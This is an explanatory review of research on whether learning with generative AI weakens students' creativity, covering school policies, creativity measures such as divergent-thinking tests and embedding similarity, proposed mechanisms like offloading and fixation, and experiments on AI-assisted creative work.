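# Does learning with AI weaken students' creativity? Mechanisms and evidence

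## What the concern claims and how creativity is measured

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code in reply to a request. Students use it to get explanations, find topics, draft essays, make pictures and solve homework problems. Many teachers, parents and researchers fear that students who rely on it will stop developing their own ideas. Others expect it to help students make things they could not have made before. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers have studied the question through experiments, classroom trials, comparisons of student writing from before and after its release, and many questionnaires. Their results can look contradictory, partly because "creativity" means different things in different studies.

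### The concern and the hope

A prominent recent statement of the concern is *A new direction for students in an AI world*, a January 2026 report by the Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington. The report concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow" its benefits, mainly because the harms undermine children's basic development and so may keep them from ever getting the benefits. The center called the project a premortem, an attempt to foresee a failure. Its staff consulted more than 500 students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists across 50 countries, reviewed over 400 studies and ran a Delphi panel, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. One teacher told the researchers that students "can't solve problems," according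 to Fortune (2026).

Creativity is usually one item in a longer list of worries. Brookings' summary of its own report discusses learning capacity, emotional well-being, trust and safety, but not creativity. The press made the link. *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), by the Boston public broadcaster GBH, said the report offered ample evidence of declines in content knowledge, critical thinking "and even creativity." Campaigners make the claim more directly. Haimson's petition to New York City's mayor and schools chancellor, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, cites growing evidence that AI can undermine creativity, along with privacy, cognitive skills and the environment.

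William Penuel (2026) reviewed the Brookings report in *NEPC Review* for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado. Penuel considered the report's breadth a strength but found that it does not systematically weigh the evidence. This limitation seems important because interviews in 50 countries are good evidence that the worry is widespread, but they provide little evidence about whether any particular student has fewer ideas than before, or how many fewer.

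Brookings has also voiced the opposite view, writing on the page of its Global Task Force on AI in Education that generative AI could transform learning by, among other things, "unleashing creativity." An MIT committee gave more concrete examples in its August 2026 report on AI in teaching (MIT, 2026). The committee wrote that instructors in the capstone software engineering class, who used to keep student projects small and somewhat unrealistic, can now reasonably expect near production-quality software within a single term. Architecture students use AI to visualize and test ideas faster than traditional drawing and modeling skills would allow.

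The hopes and the fears are largely about different things, so both could be right. The MIT examples concern what students can make with AI, whereas the teacher who says students can't solve problems is talking about what they can do themselves.

### How many students use AI, and what schools have decided

The Higher Education Policy Institute surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, with sponsorship from Kortext, a digital learning company. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong) found that 95% use AI in some form and 94% use generative AI to support work that counts toward their marks. Among US teenagers, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% have used chatbots for help with schoolwork and about four in ten have used them to create or edit images or videos. The California School Boards Association's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* quotes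 Pew's breakdown, in which only one teenager in ten does all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 21% do some, 23% a little and 45% none. These figures don't distinguish students who ask for a plot from those who ask for a spelling check, and that difference matters a good deal for creativity.

School systems have begun to limit students' use of AI. On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from 2-K, its program for two-year-olds, through 8th grade, which affects nearly 600,000 students. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), schools chancellor Kamar Samuels named creativity among the things the rules should protect. The city makes exceptions for students with disabilities, multilingual learners and career programs, and allows supervised pilots for at most 50,000 high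 school students. The same day, Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest district, disclosed that it had blocked generative AI on the laptops and tablets it issues to an estimated 378,000 students, as Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). Students there can still use generative AI on their own devices unless they sign in to a district profile. The district told K-12 Dive that the restriction applies for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews instructional use and safeguards. The MIT committee advised against any uniform rule and recommended that every class post its own AI policy, with reasons tied to what students are supposed to learn. Levy's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) told faculty that this remained optional for fall 2026.

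### Creativity, innovation and over-reliance

Creativity here means producing ideas that are both new and suited to the task, so neither a random string of words nor a correct recital of the textbook is creative. Few school essays contain an idea that is new to the world, so in education the standard is usually whether the idea is new to the student or unusual among classmates. AI complicates this standard because a chatbot can give a student an idea that is new to them but not their own.

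Innovation means developing a new idea into something that people use, such as a product, method or service. A sketch of a better bicycle lock may be creative, and it becomes an innovation when someone builds the lock and cyclists use it. Creativity and innovation don't always occur together. A student may have good ideas but never finish anything, or may turn someone else's idea into a working product.

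Over-reliance means letting AI do thinking that the student needs to practice, or accepting its output without judging it. The amount of use alone therefore doesn't show whether a student is over-relying on AI. A student who has a chatbot fix commas is probably over-relying on it in a punctuation lesson, but probably not when writing a short story. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, such as a calculator, and can be harmless. AI dependence is a score on a questionnaire about how much people rely on AI. Different questionnaires measure different things, and a high score does not necessarily reflect over-reliance.

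### Three claims in one

The sentence "AI weakens students' creativity" can express at least three claims.

One claim is that the products students make with AI, such as stories, designs or solutions, are less creative than those they make without it. Researchers test this by comparing work students produce while they have access to AI with work produced without it.

Another claim is that working with AI weakens students' own ability, so they have fewer or poorer ideas without it. Testing this requires an unassisted test, which everyone takes without AI whether or not they used it earlier, and a comparison group that worked without AI. Students can improve over a semester with AI and still improve less than they would have without it, and a teacher who compares only September with December would miss the loss. Lower scores on an unassisted test could reflect a dip ten minutes after closing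 the chatbot or a deficit that lasts for months, which are very different findings.

The remaining claim concerns variety across students. Homogenization means that ideas or texts by different people become more alike. It is a property of a group, so nobody can detect it by reading one essay.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false, as three hypothetical creative writing classes show. In the first, students invent their own plots and then have a chatbot rewrite every sentence in bland, even prose. Judges may find the stories duller, but the plots are as varied as before and the students lose none of their skill at inventing them, so only the claim about the product holds. In the second, students each give the chatbot very different material and get back a good, distinctive plot, week after week. The stories are excellent and nothing alike, but by the end of term the students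 struggle to invent a plot unaided, so only the claim about ability holds. In the third, students use the chatbot once, all receive roughly the same clever twist, and all write better stories around it. The following week they write without AI as well as they ever did, so only the claim about variety holds.

These cases are invented, and in real classrooms the effects may well occur together. Whether they do depends on the mechanism, such as AI taking over the practice a student needs or causing fixation, which is getting stuck near an example one has seen. But the cases show why each claim needs its own evidence. An experiment in which AI raises the quality of stories doesn't show what the writers can do without it.

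### Tests of divergent and convergent thinking

Divergent thinking means producing many different ideas in response to an open question. A standard test of it is the Alternative Uses Task, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford and his colleagues developed in the mid-twentieth century. Test-takers have a few minutes to write down unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. Suppose a student suggests building a wall, building a barbecue, holding a door open, holding down papers, and grinding the brick into red paint. Scorers count the number of ideas (fluency), which is five here, and the number of kinds of idea (flexibility), which is three (building, weight, and pigment). They also score how unusual the ideas are (originality) by checking how many other people in the sample gave the same answer, asking judges, or using software to estimate how far the answer's meaning is from the word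 "brick."

The choice of originality score matters when students use AI. If thirty students all take the pigment idea from the same chatbot, a scorer who counts rare answers will mark it down as common, while judges who rate each answer by itself may still rate it highly. Fluency also affects originality scores, since someone who writes twenty answers has more chances of a rare one than someone who writes five, so careful researchers average over a person's answers or score only the best few. And because a chatbot can list uses for a brick almost indefinitely, the number of ideas on a list made with AI is very weak evidence about the student.

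Convergent thinking is finding the only answer, or the best one, that fits a set of constraints. Researchers often measure it with the Remote Associates Test, which the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick introduced in the 1960s. A person sees three words, such as cottage, Swiss and cake, and looks for one word that goes with all of them (cheese). The score is the number of correct answers, so judges' opinions don't affect it. But the test depends heavily on vocabulary and familiarity with English phrases, so it can penalize students who are working in a second language. It is also debatable how much creativity it takes to find a word that the test's designer already had in mind. A student could get worse at one of these two tests and stay the same on the other, so any finding should name the test used.

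### Judges and questionnaires

Stories, drawings, designs and business ideas have no answer key, so researchers ask judges to rate them. In the method that the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in the early 1980s, several people who know the field rate each work independently, using their own sense of what is creative, and the researchers then check how far the ratings agree. In studies of AI, the judges should also not know who had access to AI, because their opinion of it could affect their scores.

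Blind rating is probably the closest of these methods to how people ordinarily judge creativity, but it has two weaknesses here. First, chatbots write smooth, correct prose, and judges may reward the polish when they are trying to rate the idea. Researchers can reduce this effect by asking for separate ratings of novelty, usefulness and writing quality, or by having judges read short summaries instead of the full texts. Second, judges who score works one by one have no reason to mark down the fifth good story for resembling the first four, so a set of stories can all get high ratings even if they are very similar.

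Self-report scales are cheaper than performance tests. Students rate how far they agree with statements such as "I come up with original ideas," often from 1 to 5, and researchers average the answers. The average measures how creative students believe they are, which may be higher or lower than their performance would suggest. A student who has just produced a good story with a chatbot's help may feel more creative, while one who worries about AI may feel less creative with no change in ability. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, so when a single questionnaire asks about both AI use and creativity, that tendency alone can produce a correlation between the two.

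### Computing how alike ideas are

To test for homogenization, researchers need a number for how alike two texts are. They commonly use an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

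The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions in the two vectors and adding the results. The bottom is the length of one vector times the length of the other, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths means that only the vectors' directions affect the result, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. For **a** = (3, 4) and **b** = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Researchers often report the distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.04.

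In a made-up example, three students, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each write a story about a lost object without AI, then a second story on a comparable prompt with AI. Judges who don't know which stories were written with AI rate all six from 1 to 5.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between Ana's and Ben's ideas | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Distance between Ana's and Chloe's ideas | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Distance between Ben's and Chloe's ideas | 0.9 | 0.3 |
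| Average distance | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Judges' average rating | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The average distance falls from (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8 to (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3 = 0.4, so by this measure the students' ideas are half as far apart, while the average rating rises by 0.6. A teacher who read only Ben's two stories would see improvement. In this example, then, the claim about variety holds but the claim about the product fails. The table doesn't measure ability. To test that, the three students would have to write again without AI, and so would three similar students who never had it.

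A distance of 0.4 between two stories has no meaning by itself, because another embedding model would give a different figure. Distances can safely be compared only within one study, with one model and similar prompts. The vectors also reflect style as well as content, so if a chatbot only corrects everyone's grammar, the texts may move closer together even though the ideas haven't changed. Finally, a class of 30 has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of students, but each student appears in 29 of them, so a researcher who treats the pairs as independent evidence will be far too confident in the result.

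### Effect size

Studies use different scales, and a gain of 0.6 on a five-point rating cannot be set directly beside a gain of two ideas on a brick test. Researchers therefore convert differences into an effect size, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within them:

d = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

If a larger trial found averages of 3.6 and 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, d would be 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student in the AI group would then score above about 69% of the other group. With a d of 0.2, that figure would be about 58%, and with a d of 0.8, about 79%. The variant g corrects d slightly downward, which matters mainly when groups are small. A negative value means the group with AI, or with a history of using it, did worse.

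The meaning of an effect size depends on how creativity was measured. A d of 0.5 for fluency while students use a chatbot and a d of 0.5 for stories they write alone a month later are evidence about different claims. An effect size also doesn't show how precise the estimate is. With 20 students in each group, a d of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.1, which is compatible with no effect and with a very large one.

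### What the tests leave out

In nearly all of these tests, the researcher chooses the problem and the student has minutes, or at most an hour or two, to respond. The tests therefore miss much of creative work, such as noticing that a problem is worth working on, abandoning approaches that fail, learning what a new approach requires, and persisting through the dull parts of a project. Scores on divergent thinking tests tend to correlate with later creative achievement, but only modestly, so a change in these scores is weak evidence about a student's future career.

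The MIT committee faced a similar problem in grading. Many instructors had responded to AI by giving more weight to exams and in-class writing or coding, where they can see who is doing the work. The committee warned that short, high-stakes tests leave little time for deliberation and send students the wrong message about substantial, creative work. Researchers face much the same tradeoff. They can measure a narrow skill cleanly in a supervised half hour without AI. A semester-long project is closer to creativity and innovation as people value them outside school, but it is very hard to know how much of the work was done by the student rather than the chatbot.

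## How AI help could displace or support creative thinking

Students' creativity probably depends more on which parts of the thinking they do themselves than on whether they use AI. Most explanations of how AI could harm or help creativity come from psychology research, done long before ChatGPT, on what happens when people hand over mental work, see an example before they start, or learn under easy conditions. Few researchers have tested these explanations directly on students' creativity, so most remain hypotheses.

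### One story in five steps

Tom, an invented twelve-year-old, has a week to write a two-page story about anything he likes.

Tom first needs a theme for his story. He can't think of one for a day, and then he remembers that his grandfather still pays for a landline that nobody calls. Finding the theme himself gives him practice in noticing that something ordinary could become a story. If he asked a chatbot for ten themes instead, he would get them in seconds and have no reason to search his own life for one, so he might never think of the landline.

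Next he thinks up things that could happen. The phone rings and it is a ghost, or a wrong number, or a burglar checking whether anyone is home. These ideas are fairly obvious, and to get past them Tom has to keep going after he feels he has run out. Eventually he thinks of the grandfather calling the house himself, from a cell phone, to hear his late wife's voice on the answering machine. A chatbot could easily have supplied this plot too, but then Tom wouldn't have practiced getting past his first ideas.

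Tom now has to choose a plot. He likes the one about the burglar, but he suspects that his friends would guess the ending. If a chatbot picks the answering machine plot for him and explains why, he can agree without forming his own view. If the chatbot only lists plots and Tom picks one, he still practices choosing, though only from the chatbot's list.

While developing his story, Tom realizes that it has no surprise because the grandfather knows about the recording. He decides to tell it through a grandchild who picks up the phone, an idea he didn't have before he started writing. In *A new kind of cognitive tool*, Kelly and Burkell (2025) argue that much of the value of writing comes from this stage, because a writer can reread, move, compare and delete thoughts on a page in ways that are hard to do mentally. A student who gives ChatGPT his own ideas and then touches up its draft skips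 this stage. Kelly and Burkell suggest that, cognitively, this may not differ much from having ChatGPT write everything. That seems too strong in Tom's case, because he would still have found his own theme and plot, though not the change of narrator.

Last, Tom revises. He notices that the middle of his story is slow and cuts half a page. If a chatbot rewrites the story, it may fix the middle without Tom noticing that it was slow. If the chatbot only comments that the middle is slow, he still has to decide whether he agrees and what to do about it, but he hasn't found the fault himself.

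Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, match kinds of help to the kinds of thinking they can remove. Complete answers can remove the need to generate ideas and recall knowledge, very directive hints the need to choose, authoritative reasons the need to justify a choice, and automatic evaluation the need to monitor one's own work. Trifonov and Levit accept some delegation, since handing over transcription or translation may not deprive a student of anything the lesson was meant to teach. The same help can be trivial for an expert and essential for a student with a disability, but replace learning for someone else.

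A general-purpose chatbot has no information about which of these cases applies unless someone provides that information. *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation* (2026) describes how, as a result, a language model can give students working in groups a useful answer that also does their creative work for them.

### Offloading and the loss of practice

Cognitive offloading often improves performance on the task at hand but reduces what people remember. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, demonstrated both effects with a copying task. Participants saw an arrangement of 12 pictures in one window on a tablet and rebuilt it in another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorize several pictures at once or keep looking back, which is a form of offloading. Half of them had to wait two seconds each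 time they looked back. These participants looked back less and performed worse on the task, but they remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test.

Two further experiments, also with 172 participants each, tested whether people could avoid the loss. When participants knew that a memory test was coming but could offload as they liked, offloading still harmed their memory. But when the researchers forced people to offload as much as possible, those who knew about the test could almost completely make up for the loss. Offloading frees some mental capacity, and people can apparently use it to learn if they have a reason to. However, these experiments measured memory for pictures in a copying task, which doesn't require people to invent anything.

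The worry with AI is more that students will never become good at having ideas than that they will forget a particular one. Kelly and Burkell argue that brainstorming is practice in creative thinking, so asking a chatbot for essay topics could hold students back, even though teachers and students widely consider it acceptable. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. On this view, a student can let AI handle spelling without getting worse at inventing plots. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) locates the danger in delegating ideas or judgment before developing a position of one's own.

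*Get the unbalance right* reviews evidence that people offload more mental work than necessary, and even more if they were previously allowed to offload. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compared how people worked on programming tasks with and without a language model. All 20 participants came up with ideas when working alone, and 18 still did so with the model. But many left some or all of the work of coming up with ideas to the model, including some who felt fully able to do it themselves. Others used it to test or narrow down ideas they already had.

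Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, tested whether people feel they think less hard when using AI. Forty current and former students of language subjects, aged 25 to 47, had up to 30 minutes to write an argument for or against using AI in education. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT 3.5. Afterwards, everyone rated four statements about their effort, attention and depth of thought from 1 to 5. The ChatGPT group averaged 2.95 and the other group 4.19, a very large difference (d ≈ 1.4).

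The result is less informative than its size suggests. One statement was "I put effort into thinking through the problem myself," and people who had just accepted an invitation to get ideas from ChatGPT could hardly agree with it fully. Ratings also varied far more in the ChatGPT group (standard deviation 1.18, against 0.45), so some in that group may have felt they worked as hard as people writing alone. Self-reports can also be a poor guide to behavior. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI knowledge and self-monitoring did not predict how they managed their use of AI or how well they did on a science task. Georgiou's experiment is evidence that people feel they put in less effort with ChatGPT, which is partly the tool's purpose, but it included no unassisted test to show whether they lost any ability.

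### Fixation on examples

A student can work hard and still produce ideas that stay close to an example. In classic experiments, Jansson and Smith gave two groups the same design problem and showed one group a sample solution. Both groups produced a similar number of designs, but the group that saw the sample produced designs closer to it. *Utilizing EEG to Explore Design Fixation during Creative Idea Generation* similarly reports that more fixated participants produced fewer kinds of solution. The researchers suggest that strong fixation affects flexibility (the variety of ideas) more than fluency (the number of ideas).

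Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested the same idea with the image generator Midjourney. They recruited 60 people with some experience in visual design, including undergraduate and graduate students, and gave them 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people had no other source of inspiration, 20 could use Google Images and 20 could use Midjourney. Raters who did not know the study's aims counted how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch.

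People who used Midjourney copied more of the example, which was the researchers' own drawing, than people who worked without help, even though the AI images might have been expected to lead them away from it. The researchers suggest that participants' fixation shaped both the prompts they wrote and their response to the images. Some participants moved away from the original example but became fixated on Midjourney's output instead.

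But Google Images increased copying nearly as much as Midjourney did. The increases were 0.27 and 0.32 on the scale of the statistical model, and their plausible ranges overlapped almost entirely. Much of the result may come from looking at pictures of any kind. The evidence that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches was also weak, and the reduction disappeared once the researchers accounted for time spent sketching. Participants had access to the tools throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether fixation lasts.

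If examples cause fixation, thinking before consulting AI should help. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 adults to list arguments supporting a health claim, such as that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write three ideas of their own first. The early users' ideas were more similar to GPT-4's (0.90 against 0.65 on the study's similarity score, d = 0.75). They also wrote fewer ideas (3.9 on average against 5.6), but this difference was not statistically significant, and the variety within each person's list did not clearly differ.

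The study design explains part of the difference in similarity, because the late users wrote at least three ideas before they could see any of GPT-4's. Still, early exposure seems able to influence people who aren't copying. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), most people who had a language model from the start used it only to summarize or clarify documents. Even this limited use appeared to anchor their later decisions about which documents and positions to pursue.

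### Effort and self-monitoring

Making practice easier can make learning worse. Psychologists call conditions that slow learners down but improve what they learn "desirable difficulties." A student who crams the night before a test may do well the next day but remember little later. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, apply this contrast between performance and learning to chatbots, and argue that studies reporting higher grades with AI often measure only performance. For Tom, the useful difficulty is the stretch after the burglar plot when he can't think of another, and a chatbot can end it immediately.

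Difficulty helps students learn only under some conditions. Trifonov and Levit note that failing before receiving an explanation can help, provided the task is within students' reach and feedback comes at the right time. Beginners may need someone to show them how first. A pupil who stares at a blank page for an hour and then gives up has practiced very little. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which the added difficulty seemed useful. Students who had to generate ideas before consulting a language model had no immediate advantage, but they gained the most on a later unassisted task.

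Easy help might also lead students to stop monitoring their own work. Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking, such as checking whether a draft answers the question. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses "metacognitive laziness" to describe a dependence on AI in which students hand over this checking and connect it less well to the task. It draws on earlier research in which a feeling of difficulty prompted people to think more analytically. Fluent answers from a chatbot may remove that feeling.

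An experiment with 117 university students who spoke English as a second language compared different kinds of support for revising an essay. The students spent two hours reading about AI and teaching methods and writing an essay on education in 2035. They then had another hour to revise it, in four randomly assigned groups that differed only in the support available. Thirty-five could ask ChatGPT for advice, 25 could chat with an expert in academic writing, 27 had software that checked features such as spelling, originality and structure, and 30 had no extra help. The researchers recorded clicks, keystrokes and page visits to infer when students were reading, writing, consulting the instructions or evaluating their work.

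The ChatGPT group improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups, including the one with the human expert. The four groups did not differ significantly in what they learned about the topic, their scores on a transfer test about AI in healthcare, or their motivation. In the records, ChatGPT users went back and forth between using the chatbot, working on their text and evaluating it. Students without help more often returned to the readings, and those with the human expert moved more often between the instructions and evaluating their essays.

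"Laziness" is a strong word for this pattern. The ChatGPT group opened the instructions and grading rubric more often than the students without help, although Yan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that students left tasks such as reviewing the criteria to the tool. The two groups did not differ in how often they planned or monitored their work. The case for laziness therefore depends on the order of students' actions and on comparisons with the other kinds of support. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness.

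The essay gain is also hard to interpret, because some students pasted in ChatGPT's sentences despite limits meant to prevent it from writing for them. Everyone had already read and drafted for two hours without AI, so one hour of help had little opportunity to reduce their knowledge. The experiment did not test creativity. If the account is right, the effect on creative work should appear mainly in choosing and revising. Survey researchers have proposed a related route, in which dependence on AI weakens critical thinking, which in turn lowers creativity.

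### Knowledge, ownership and confidence

New ideas usually combine things a person already knows. A student who knows nothing about hinges, for example, will struggle to design a better door. If students let AI answer questions they would otherwise have studied, they may have less knowledge to combine. Some experiments on AI homework help have found losses of subject knowledge, but lower exam scores are only indirect evidence about creativity.

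More knowledge doesn't always help, either. *How minimal executive feedback influences creative idea generation* describes a classic puzzle in which people have a pair of pliers and must tie together two hanging cords that are too far apart to hold at once. The solution is to tie the pliers to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people think only of what pliers are normally for. A chatbot that suggested the pendulum would help them see past the pliers' usual purpose.

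Students may also feel that ideas they develop with AI aren't theirs. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who used GPT-4 from the start rated their ownership of the ideas at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those who wrote their own ideas before using it. The early users also reported less control over the work. Their confidence in their ability to produce creative ideas (creative self-efficacy) fell from 5.1 to 4.6 during the task, while the late users' confidence barely changed. One early user said the AI's speed made it seem that there was "no point in putting in the thought, time, or work."

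Someone who loses confidence after using AI may make less effort the next time, with or without AI. This is speculation, because Qin and colleagues did not test anyone afterwards, and a dip in confidence after one 20-minute task may not last. The early users' lower sense of ownership may also be accurate, since their ideas were closer to GPT-4's. The role AI plays seems to matter too. Qin and colleagues cite work by McGuire and others in which people who wrote poetry with AI felt more creatively capable, and produced more original work, than people who only edited AI-generated text.

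### How AI could help

An example can also remind people of things they would not have thought of alone. Qin and colleagues discuss a theory that people brainstorm by searching their memory, and that someone else's idea can either direct the search somewhere new or interrupt it, depending on when it arrives. If the chatbot suggests a burglar, Tom may remember a real break-in on his street and write about the neighbors.

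AI suggestions can help students think creatively even when the suggestions aren't very good. In *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), a group of design students called AI's suggestions generic but said they helped the group "react to what we agreed or disagreed with." *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an undergraduate design course that added language models to group brainwriting, in which people write down ideas and build on each other's. This increased both the number and the range of ideas. *Who Thinks First?* cites an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which high exposure to AI examples increased the diversity of the group's ideas without significantly changing individual creativity.

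AI could also support creativity by freeing up working memory. If Tom has to concentrate on spelling, he has less attention left for the plot, so a tool that handles the spelling could improve his story and give him more practice at storytelling. In *Does generative AI dependence foster creativity?*, Gu (2026) applies this argument to sports students, who might leave lower-level analysis to AI and concentrate on tactics. Gu also expects AI help to make students more confident and therefore more creative, the opposite of what happened to Qin's early users.

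The main uncertainty is what students do with the attention they save. Yan and colleagues point out that a lighter load does not necessarily lead to deeper engagement. The copying experiments suggest that people can redirect their effort when they know they will need to remember something. Tom might do the same if he knew he would have to write next week's story in class without a chatbot.

Some students would produce nothing without AI help. Many design groups in *SuperSkillsStack* reported that AI helped them past creative blocks. An image generator can let a student who draws badly see an idea, decide that it looks wrong and try another. Using the generator doesn't improve the student's drawing, as lessons would, but a student who would otherwise have given up gets some practice at choosing and revising.

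Feedback is perhaps the most promising form of help, because it can come after the student has done the thinking. A chatbot can discuss every draft on the evening it is written, which a teacher with 30 pupils can't do. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, students with the checking software evaluated their work more often than those without help, while the ChatGPT users did not. The software used a GPT-based classifier to analyze essay structure, so AI feedback evidently doesn't have to discourage self-monitoring.

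But students may not ask AI for feedback when they could ask it to write for them. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), some students pasted in their own drafts and asked for a critique rather than edits. Only 10 of the 36 students used AI for this kind of reflection in any depth.

### What each account predicts without AI

These explanations predict different results on a test taken without AI. The table compares students who worked with AI to similar students who worked without it.

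| Proposed effect of AI | Expected result on an unassisted test |
|---|---|
| Students offload the practice of having ideas | Fewer or weaker ideas |
| Students become fixated on AI's examples | As many ideas, but closer to the examples and to one another |
| AI removes desirable difficulties | Weaker results on later tests, even if work during practice looked better |
| Students stop monitoring their work | As many ideas, but poorer choices and less revision |
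| Students learn less about the subject | Fewer or less varied ideas on that subject, with little change on everyday topics |
| Ownership and confidence fall | Less persistence, and so fewer ideas |
| AI's ideas serve as starting points | Equally varied or more varied ideas |
| AI relieves routine load | Equal or better ideas, if students spent the saved effort on them |
| AI helps students past a blank page or weak drawing skill | Equal or better ideas, but no improvement in the skill that AI supplied |
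| AI gives feedback | Equal or better ideas, with better choices and revision |

Only counting the uses students list for a brick would miss fixation, because fixated students may list as many as anyone else. Measuring how similar their ideas are would reveal it. Changing the topic would help distinguish fixation from lack of practice. AI's plots about telephones should have little influence on a student's story about a shipwreck, but a student who never practiced inventing plots should struggle with both topics.

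Students who do worse just after losing access to AI have not necessarily lost ability. Riva and colleagues caution that the drop may reflect motivation or the sudden change in conditions. Studies of adults are also weak evidence about children, and vice versa, because an adult novelist who uses a chatbot for a month already has skills that may weaken, whereas a child may never acquire them.

Equal scores are probably the hardest result to interpret. AI may have had no effect, or fixation may have reduced students' originality while good feedback restored it. Trifonov and Levit also warn against treating an unchanged unassisted score as a decline, since students can miss out on a gain without losing an ability.

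### Calculators and search engines

People who consider these fears exaggerated often point to calculators. Kelly and Burkell recount that 72% of respondents to a mid-1970s survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher* opposed giving seventh graders calculators. Critics expected students to lose skills they no longer practiced. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies that found calculators instead improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

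This is good evidence against the claim that any tool which does mental work must weaken its users. It is less relevant to chatbots, because a calculator performs one routine step and leaves the student to decide what to calculate. Students also typically learn arithmetic before they are allowed to use a calculator for it. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between earlier digital tools, which mostly supported narrow, low-level tasks, and generative AI, which can also take over synthesis, planning and creative work. The calculator is a fair comparison when Tom has a chatbot check his spelling, but not when it plots his story, because writing the prompt is then his only equivalent of deciding what to calculate.

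Kelly and Burkell suggest a closer parallel in navigation systems, which take over most of a complex task. A review they cite found that people who rely more on GPS know their surroundings less well and have less faith in their sense of direction. But people who navigate badly also use GPS more, so the correlation makes any harm look larger than it is.

Search engines are a better comparison for generating ideas. In *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025) gave 244 undergraduates three minutes to list uses for an umbrella or a shield, with or without Google. At the time, Google offered many suggestions for umbrellas and hardly any for shields. Students with Google listed an average of 9.7 uses for an umbrella, compared with 7.8 for students without it. For the shield, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

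The researchers then combined the lists of randomly chosen students into simulated groups and counted the distinct uses in each group. For umbrellas, small groups produced more distinct uses with Google, but groups of nine or more produced more without it. Overlapping suggestions partly explain this, since 13 of the 68 students who googled umbrellas gave the same first three uses in the same order. For shields, groups of every size produced more distinct uses without Google, even though there was little to copy, so overlapping suggestions can't be the whole explanation. Ratings of idea quality were less clear because the two raters disagreed badly.

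A chatbot's effect may be weaker or stronger than a search engine's. It can give each student a different list, but it can also suggest uses for a shield, for which Google offered almost nothing. Oppenheimer and Patterson collected their data before Google added AI answers to its results. They did not ask the students to try again without Google, so the experiment provides no evidence that the students became less able to think of uses themselves.

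## Experiments on creative work done with AI at hand

In most experiments comparing creative work done with and without AI, raters judged individual pieces made with AI somewhat more creative, but those pieces also resembled one another more. The participants were mostly adults doing one short task, and many were not students.

### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known study with this result is Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults on an assigned topic, such as an adventure on another planet. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

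Raters found stories 5.4% more novel when writers could get one AI idea and 8.1% more novel when they could get up to five. They also rated these stories 3.7% and 9.0% more useful, a measure of how well a story suited its intended readers and how likely it was to become a published book. Raters also found stories by writers with access to up to five ideas more enjoyable and better written, but no funnier. Writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the groups.

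People who had done badly on a short test beforehand, listing ten words as different in meaning as possible, benefited most. With up to five AI ideas, the lowest scorers' stories improved by 10.7% in novelty and 11.5% in usefulness, which put them level with those of the highest scorers, who gained very little. A teacher who read only the finished stories would therefore have found it much harder to tell who was good at coming up with ideas.

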